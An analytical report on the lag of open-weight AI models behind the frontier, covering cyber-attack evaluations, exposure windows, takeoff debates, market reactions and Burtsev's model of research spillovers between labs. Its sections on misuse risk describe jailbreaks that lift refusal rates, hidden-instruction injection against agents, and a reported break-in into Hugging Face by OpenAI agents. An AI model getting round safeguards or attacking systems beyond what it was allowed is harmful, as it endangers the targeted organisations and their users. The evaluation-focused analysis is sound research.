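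The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a "cyber range", a simulated company network that an AI agent attacks in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI's internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had found lags of six to ten months. AISI warns that these results cover only hacking and do not support conclusions about other skills.

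The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that the model matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a public index from the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

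In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
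| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on scores alone) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Public index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Almost 7 months |
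| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag alone range from 3.4 months to almost seven, so much of the variation between estimates comes from the tests. Public benchmarks overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 78% respectively. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

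Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. Researchers who want to keep a test private often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, and if those companies serve the models badly, the scores come out too low. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested.

Researchers also measure the lag from different dates. Epoch AI starts from the last day the older closed model led, while AISI compares release dates. If a closed model leads for three months and an open model matches it one month after it loses the lead, Epoch AI's method gives a lag of one month and AISI's gives four. Neither method can include closed laboratories' unreleased models, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer than any of these figures.

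The trend is also unclear. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek R1, the first strong open model that reasons step by step, arrived only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has risen to four months, from three for January 2023 to October 2025, while AISI's range has fallen. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the AISI results that the gap is shrinking. The hacking evidence supports this up to June 2026, but Barry's October estimate shows no further fall.

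### How open models keep up

Matching an existing model takes much less compute than building the first of its kind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it labels this figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which used roughly an eleventh as much compute and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0.

The best-known claims of low training costs came from DeepSeek. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, puts the cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model is rewarded for good answers, at about $294,000. The base model cost an estimated $5.6 million, compared with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Later analysts have doubted DeepSeek's figures, which are mostly self-reported and leave out earlier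 research and failed experiments.

Another way to keep up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3, its July 2026 model.

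Distillation has a known weakness on long tasks. Suppose a copied model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step. Over $T$ steps, the probability of at least one departure is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the chance of at least one departure is 10% for a 10-step task and 63% for a 100-step task. After a departure, the copy is in a situation its training data did not cover. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised on its own mistakes and is more likely to recover.

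That might explain why open models do worst on long attacks. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this gap as support for the distillation allegations, but having too few chips or doing little training on hacking would produce a similar result. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they cannot keep a long plan going.

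Distillation also requires a teacher model that outsiders can query. Closed labs already hide their models' full reasoning and slow down accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk. If they kept their best models for internal research, rivals could not distil them until release.

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

A lag measured in months does not tell anyone how much stronger the leader is. If effective compute at the frontier multiplies by $g$ each year, a lag of $L$ months corresponds to a ratio of

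$$G = g^{L/12}.$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader has 2.2 times as much as a developer four months behind. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the leader has 4.6 times as much. Tenfold is near the low end of what current growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency implies.

Test scores are just as hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on its index. That gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to achieve. The lag is shorter partly because of the 5% rule and partly because Epoch AI counts from the end of the older model's lead. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months at its own level of ability, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of it on the same index.

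Suppose the frontier speeds up from tenfold to hundredfold growth a year, and open models start four months behind. The table shows where the open models would stand a year later under three assumptions.

| Open-weight developers | Lag after a year | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stay four months behind | 4 months | 4.6 |
| Keep the same ratio | 2 months | 2.2 |
| Continue to grow tenfold a year | 8 months | 22 |

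So far the lag has stayed within a few months of its earlier values while the frontier has advanced quickly, which favours the top row. But this pattern may not hold if AI itself drives the acceleration. Open developers can share in a speed-up that comes from better chips or published methods, but not in one that comes from a system that a single laboratory uses internally to do its research. In that case the bottom row becomes more likely.

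In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI had measured the shorter lag on models from before that jump, and it warned that open models might not repeat the jump as quickly. The one recent test came three months later, when Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. However, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve some long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025, and that closed models had first solved only a few months before Kimi K3.

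### The exposure window

The lag determines when the exposure window opens, and the speed of the defenders determines when it closes. Suppose that a capability first appears in a closed model, that defences are ready after $D$ months, and that an open-weight model has the capability after $L$ months. The window is

$$W = \max(D-L,\ 0).$$

If defences take 12 months and the open release takes 4, people are exposed for 8 months. If both take 12 months, there is no exposure. As long as defences take longer than the open release, each extra month of lag before the release shortens the exposure by a month, as does each month by which defenders speed up. With $D=12$, the change in AISI's lag estimates from 6–10 months to 4–7 would lengthen the exposure from 2–6 months to 5–8.

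The lag is much easier to measure than $D$, which differs for every kind of attack and every organisation. A remedy works only once people install it. In a study that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The open model was already available, so the window lasted until users received the update. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

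A single value for $L$ is also too simple, because $L$ depends on the attacker's hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so only people with access to a large server can run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year. With $D=12$, people might therefore be exposed to well-equipped attackers for eight months and to attackers working at home for little or no time, although attackers who rent servers risk being noticed by the provider.

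If the frontier speeds up while $D$ and $L$ stay the same, each window keeps its length but more of them overlap. With one new dangerous capability a year and eight-month windows, people are exposed two-thirds of the time. With three a year, two windows are open on average, and the same security staff have to deal with both.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack, on the network of a fictional research company. The network had no defenders. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one would pass the same test by about the middle of 2027. AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow.

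### What an open model adds to the danger

The risk a dangerous open model adds is the difference between what attackers can do with it and what they could do without it. A criminal could already search the web, hire an expert or try to trick a closed model.

Suppose ten groups want to carry out an attack, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding with the web and a closed model with safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If an open model raises each group's chance to 5%, the total rises to 40%, so the model adds 30 percentage points. With only two such groups, it adds 8. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that the added risk depends on both the model and how many people want to do harm and lack only the skill.

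Most of the risk an open model adds comes from missing safeguards. The main protection left is training the model to refuse, which is unreliable even before anyone removes it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an obviously criminal purpose but none of ten agentic tasks that asked it to develop an attack on software. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

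Average performance can also understate the danger, because attackers can retry. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, each failed attempt may set off an alarm, and ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

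The measurements are weaker for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models. But CAISI's test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much closer the answers would bring anyone to making a weapon.

### Would open models matter in a fast takeoff?

Soon after *AI 2027* was published, Andrew Dickson objected in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) that the scenario mentions open-source AI only once, as something activists talk about. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. Dickson argued that a year-old system is still dangerous if its users include terrorists and hostile states, since nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

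Dickson gives an example from the story. In February 2028, a system called Safer-3 can produce plans for mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which could destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could have such plans by February 2029, and the story continues until 2030. Dickson asks how a system can be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next.

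Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion that a model a year behind is irrelevant. He thinks a minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the story's February 2027 model in 2028. By then, he said, many superintelligent systems would be working for the government with access to its intelligence data. They would probably find any terrorists who were building a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if the terrorists succeeded. He said he was not confident about this.

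For the years before 2028, he argues instead that open models would not be good enough to create a deadly virus by themselves, and that few groups want one. He would worry much more if someone showed him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise.

Kokotajlo expects $D$ to be shorter than $L$ because he thinks superintelligence will provide the defence before the open model arrives. This requires a fast takeoff, a government that uses the new systems for surveillance on an unprecedented scale, and systems that obey. Dickson's argument requires a lag that stays short, a developer willing to publish dangerous models, and enough people who would misuse them. It also requires a period in which open models are dangerous and the defences are not ready, which could occur even if superintelligence is near.

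The newer lag estimates support Dickson's argument. With a one-year lag, an open model as good as the story's human-level AI of mid-2027 would appear in mid-2028, a few months after superintelligence. With a four-month lag, it would appear in the autumn of 2027, several months before superintelligence. But the four-month estimate is for the lag behind models that customers can use, and the story's company uses its best systems internally first. Its competitors might also stop publishing weights once they saw what the models could do.

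Dickson's strongest point is that if protection comes mainly from superintelligence, anything that delays superintelligence lengthens $D$ without necessarily changing $L$. Suppose open models reach some dangerous ability after 12 months. If defensive superintelligence takes 9 months, there is no window. If a treaty or a technical obstacle delays it to 36 months, the window lasts two years, unless people have built other defences by then. A slowdown could therefore reduce the danger of losing control of AI but increase the danger of misuse.

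A commenter on Dickson's post raised another difficulty with government limits on open models. Retraining a small open model for about $4,500 had made it competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics, though useless for almost everything else. Governments can find a giant data centre, as they can a uranium enrichment plant, but they would struggle to find retraining runs that small.

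### What people gain from open weights

Dickson calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods and does not favour restricting open models today. Users of an open model don't have to worry that a company will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the weights. Sharing also lets researchers at different laboratories build on one another's advances.

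Open models are also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Low prices help small organisations that could not otherwise afford to test their own security, but they help attackers just as much.

How well open weights preserve checks on power depends on how large followers' disadvantage is, as well as how many months behind they are. In a fast takeoff, a follower four months behind might have a fifth of the leader's effective compute. Running a very large model also takes chips that most people don't have. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Open weights therefore give universities, companies and smaller states some independence from the leading laboratories, but much less influence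 than the leaders have.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. This one successful defence shows that open models can be useful in a crisis, but most hospitals and small firms lack specialists like Hugging Face's.

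Defenders who use open models also have to protect the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. These were the highest and lowest rates, but open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

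### Do open releases reduce investment?

Open releases could also slow progress by making it less profitable. If a laboratory can charge a high price only until an open equivalent appears, shortening the lag from eight months to four gives it half as long to recover its training costs. But cheap models could create so much demand that the industry buys more chips. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, examines both possibilities by comparing how investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

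| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |

The overall market fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Investors apparently concluded that the industry would need fewer chips than they had thought. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran more slowly. Investors learned little about chip demand from its release but a lot about competition, so the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese companies that sell similar models and little else.

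Taboga does not treat these figures as estimates of the releases' effects. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, and what they expected in January 2025 turned out to be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

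Usage grew even faster on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, where weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but their traffic still grew almost fortyfold. Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the shift to open models was probably slower elsewhere.

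The price premium for closed models has also lasted longer than the capability lag. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at roughly six times the price of open models, even though open models achieved about 90% of their performance. Customers were paying for reliability, support and tools, and to avoid the trouble of switching. Taboga argues that open models mainly shift profits from companies that sell only a model to those that own data centres, popular products or customer relationships.

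This is evidence against the idea that a strong, cheap open model quickly deprives the industry of money, though it doesn't establish that open releases raised investment, since spending might have grown even faster without them. Cheap models can strengthen the economic loop for the whole industry by increasing demand for chips, while weakening it for the laboratory whose product they imitate. A forecast of AI progress based only on the leading company could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

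Open releases do not seem to have made the leading laboratories less eager to race. American companies responded to Kimi K3 by quickly releasing a series of new products. In Gan's model, laboratories slow down because immediate publication leaves them no lead, whereas the real leaders still have a lead of a few months and customers who stay.

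## Can advances shared between rivals speed up the whole field?

When a follower copies the leader's methods in RAND's two-bloc model, the only effect is to shrink the lead. In practice, the follower may improve what it copied, and the leader can then copy the improvement back. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) works out when such exchanges make a whole field of laboratories accelerate, even though none of them would accelerate alone.

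### How an improvement reproduces

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with a reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is the gain that better AI returns to research if nothing gets in the way.
- $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. Some AI-written code fails its tests, and some ideas wait for reviewers or for chips to try them on.
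- $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder as AI improves.

Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 5% more productive, but only 60% of that gain gets through testing and into the next system. Research then becomes 3% more productive. The improvement also uses up some easy ideas, which makes further progress 2.5% harder. The ratio of these two percentages, the reproduction number, is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, so the effect grows from one development cycle to the next. If progress had become 4% harder, the number would be 0.75 and the effect would fade. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold using elasticities.

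Extra researchers and chips make the field advance faster, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner, so in Burtsev's basic model they do not change this number. If the number is slightly above 1, progress may look ordinary at first.

The speed of the acceleration depends partly on the delay before an improvement reaches a new system that researchers can use. With a reproduction number of 1.1, an effect takes about seven cycles to double. If a cycle lasts six months, doubling takes about 3.6 years, and extra effort cannot shorten that.

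### The reference case

Burtsev's equation for the growth of capability is

$$\dot x = r\,(1-x)^2\,e^{\Phi}$$

Here $x$ is AI capability, which runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of what the current research paradigm can reach. The basic pace of research is $r$. The factor $(1-x)^2$ slows progress near the limit, and $e^{\Phi}$ is the factor by which AI speeds up research. $\Phi$ adds up the surviving gain, $\chi a$, over all the capability reached so far, with a delay of half a year.

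Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 on this scale and superintelligence at 0.8. The pace $r$ is set so that AGI would arrive in 24 years, around 2050, if AI gave research no help. Superintelligence would then take another 72 years. In the reference case, with $a=3$, AGI arrives after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later. The table applies Burtsev's formulas to four points along the way.

| Capability | Surviving fraction $\chi$ | Hardening $\sigma$ | Reproduction number |
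|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 |

The number rises at first because laboratories get better at using what AI contributes, then falls when ideas become scarce. It is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30. A new paradigm that moved the limit outward would raise it again.

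### Adding a second laboratory

With several laboratories, each has its own internal reproduction number, and each pair has a transfer in either direction. Burtsev arranges these in a matrix. For two laboratories with an internal number of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.3 each way, it is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.3\\ 0.3 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix represents the laboratory receiving an improvement, and each column the laboratory that made it. Applying the matrix repeatedly shows what happens to an improvement over time. After enough rounds, its total effect grows or shrinks by a constant factor each round. That factor is the matrix's spectral radius, which Burtsev uses as the reproduction number of the whole network.

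Suppose laboratory A makes an improvement of size 1. The table follows its effects.

| Cycle | A with no exchange | Both, transfer 0.1 | Both, transfer 0.3 | A's share, transfer 0.3 | B's share, transfer 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

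With a transfer of 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair even though they would fade in either laboratory alone. With a transfer of 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.9, so improvements still fade, but more slowly than they would in isolation.

The transfer has to run both ways. For two laboratories with the same internal number $k$ and transfers $t_1$ and $t_2$, the spectral radius is

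$$\rho = k+\sqrt{t_1 t_2}.$$

If B copies A at 0.6 and A learns nothing from B, the square root is zero and the network's number stays at 0.8. The total effect rises to about 1.66 over three cycles, then fades. A follower that only imitates can therefore catch up without making the field self-amplifying.

More laboratories help too. If each one has an internal number of 0.8 and passes 0.1 to each of the others, the total is 0.9 with two laboratories, 1.0 with three and 1.1 with four. This sum counts each laboratory's contribution as new, so it overstates the effect when several discover the same thing.

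Burtsev proves the condition for several laboratories only when transfers arrive without delay. For a single laboratory, the proof covers any delay, and the length of the delay affects how fast amplification happens but not whether it happens.

### Three ways to organise the field

Burtsev compares three configurations. In the first, closed laboratories improve mainly through their own work. The second is an open ecosystem of three actors, each below 1 on its own, that share a great deal. The third is global competition between blocs that put in more effort but learn from each other slowly and unevenly. The effort figure multiplies the basic pace $r$, and all times are in years.

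| | Reference | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Internal loops | Start at 0.75 | Leader starts at 1.00, others below | All below 1 | All below 1 |
| Transfer | None | Weak | Strong | Uneven; network number about 1.15 |
| Time to first AGI | 12.9 | 10.4 | 9.75 | 8.97 |
| From AGI to superintelligence | 11.8 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
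| Time to first superintelligence | 24.7 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |

Global competition reaches AGI first, but the open ecosystem has the shortest transition and overtakes it before superintelligence. Raising effort by 20% makes research 20% faster at every level of capability, whereas the extra feedback from sharing compounds as capability grows. If transfers add 1 to the surviving gain, then ignoring the delay, they make research about 1.1 times as fast at a capability of 0.1, 1.6 times at AGI and 2.2 times at superintelligence. Sharing therefore matters less than extra effort at the start but more later, when each laboratory has more of the others' work to build on.

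The leading closed laboratory starts with a reproduction number of 1.00, compared with 0.75 in the reference case, and has a shorter delay. These two assumptions, rather than rivalry, could explain much of its two-and-a-half-year advantage over the reference case.

Each configuration also changes effort, delay and transfer at once. If delay is ignored, the time to reach any level of capability is inversely proportional to effort, so the effect of effort can be roughly removed. At an effort of 1.0, the open ecosystem would reach AGI in about 8 years and global competition in about 10.5, slightly later than the closed laboratories. Global competition therefore reaches AGI early because it is assumed to raise effort by a fifth, while openness is assumed to lower it by a fifth.

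Openness might lower effort by much more than that, as immediate publication does in Gan's model. If effort in the open ecosystem fell to about 0.6, the ecosystem would reach AGI no sooner than the reference case. Its transition would still be shorter than under global competition as long as effort stayed above roughly 0.5, so Burtsev's result for the transition survives a larger drop in effort than the result for when AGI is first reached.

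A shortage of chips could undo both. The three configurations assume that hardware keeps up with software, but Burtsev drops this assumption in a separate example, where superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and the available compute grows by about 28% a year. If the field has eight times the compute that AGI needs when AGI arrives, the reference case never runs short. But compute would still have to grow 12.5-fold, which takes ten years at that rate, far longer than the open ecosystem's 2.8 years. The closed laboratories and the competing blocs would also run short.

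But at the recent rate of about fivefold a year, the same increase would take about 19 months. Whether sharing can shorten the transition to under three years may therefore depend on whether chip supply keeps growing nearly that fast.

Burtsev describes these numbers as illustrations. Nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ for AI research, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are arbitrary. Effort, delay and transfers are exogenous, so laboratories in the model never decide to keep a finding secret because a rival is close. The model also leaves out the probability of a disaster, so it cannot show whether a shorter transition would be safer.

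### How much do laboratories learn from each other?

Some advances have spread quickly between rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how an academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. Its program scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own step-by-step reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also includes a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic built one in about two weeks.

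Once a laboratory knows that something is possible, it can focus on it and skip the dead ends. But the delay before rivals catch up starts before the release. Buck and Anders point out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI's work on o1 had existed for about ten months when the company made it public. Adding the few months that rivals needed gives a delay of about a year, which is closer to Burtsev's global competition than to the open ecosystem.

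Epoch AI doubts that copying lets a laboratory make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, partly because the leaders also copy. They read the academic literature, study open models and hire from smaller competitors. This makes it harder for followers to catch up, but it could speed up the whole field, because the network's number can exceed that of its best member only when advances flow both ways.

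The size of the effect is much harder to establish. Epoch AI cites research finding that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. This elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3 does not directly give the transfer in the two-laboratory example, because it measures how investors value a firm, in industries where AI was not doing the research. Epoch AI's other evidence suggests that copying replaces little of a laboratory's own work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which are well behind the leaders, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

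#### People

Researchers who change firms carry unwritten methods with them. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI staff made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet on average, 73% of the most central American firms in the network of AI moves kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network of non-AI moves.

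We would expect that turnover if no firm could keep its advantage to itself, but it could also have other causes, such as a rush of new companies. Li and colleagues measure staff moves and market value, not whether a new employer's research improved, and they give a bank that hires a data scientist as much weight as a frontier laboratory. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that AI investment in one firm raises productivity in others through staff moves, but allows that AI expertise may be more specific to its setting than ordinary IT skills. A researcher who leaves behind a large laboratory's tools and data may therefore contribute less than expected to a new employer.

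Engineers move unevenly between the leading laboratories. According to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported in Fortune (2025), engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If knowledge moved in the same proportion, it would help the field less than the number of moves suggests. In the two-laboratory example, splitting the total transfer of 0.6 in a ratio of 8 to 1 instead of equally lowers the network's number from 1.1 to 0.99.

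Knowledge probably moves more evenly than people do, since those who leave keep talking to former colleagues. Departing staff also go to several different companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others, including Jeff Dean, DeepMind's long-time chief scientist, founded companies. Each new laboratory they start adds a row and a column to Burtsev's matrix.

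#### Publications and open models

AI companies are sharing less through publication. According to Nolan, DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers so that competitors would benefit less from its research. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest models. In Burtsev's terms, an embargo lengthens the delay, while permanent secrecy lowers the transfer and could take the network below 1. DeepMind's restrictions may also have backfired. Zeki Data, the firm that compiled Nolan's figures, thinks they made the laboratory less attractive to researchers, and people who leave take their knowledge with them.

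Open-weight models now spread some of the knowledge that papers used to. Buck and Anders note that these models reveal a lot about how their developers trained them. But a company can change its mind about releasing weights. Epoch AI recounts that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek R1's success, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has wavered. Because the transfer depends on such decisions, a fixed number in a matrix is a poor way to model it.

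Algorithmic insights can also leak without a laboratory's permission. According to a RAND report on protecting them, they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal them. Laboratories can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but not what their staff know.

Buck and Anders estimate that, despite all this leakage, the private information a safety researcher gets by working inside a leading AI company is currently worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The figure, which concerns information useful for safety, is Buck's guess, though staff he asked at AI companies gave a similar one. The post names only a few technical secrets that mattered, such as the "Chinchilla" rules for balancing a model's size against its training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published them.

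Rivalry helps to limit how much laboratories keep hidden. Buck and Anders argue that competition forces them to release new models soon after finishing them, which shows everyone what is possible. If one company pulled clearly ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it would be free to keep its best systems to itself, and less gossip might reach its rivals. Fewer advances would then spread to other laboratories just as the leader's internal feedback loop between AI and research got stronger.

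In the two-laboratory example, suppose the internal number rises from 0.8 to 1.05 while the transfer falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The network's number is 1.1 before and after. Before the change, stopping all exchange between the laboratories would have lowered it to 0.8 and ended the amplification. After the change, stopping exchange would lower it only to 1.05, so each laboratory could keep accelerating by itself.

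## How do jobs, wages and output feed back into the pace of AI research?

Burtsev's model treats the laboratories' research effort as given, so they never run short of staff, money or public tolerance. AI's effects on work can change all three. The labour market can affect AI research through four paths, some of which speed it up while others slow it down, and some act faster than others.

| Path | Effect on the pace of AI research | Likely delay |
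|---|---|---|
| AI takes over researchers' tasks | Faster, until the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest | Months |
| Automation brings in revenue, which buys chips | Faster | Months for one company, years for a whole economy |
| Companies hire fewer beginners, so fewer people become researchers | Slower | Several years |
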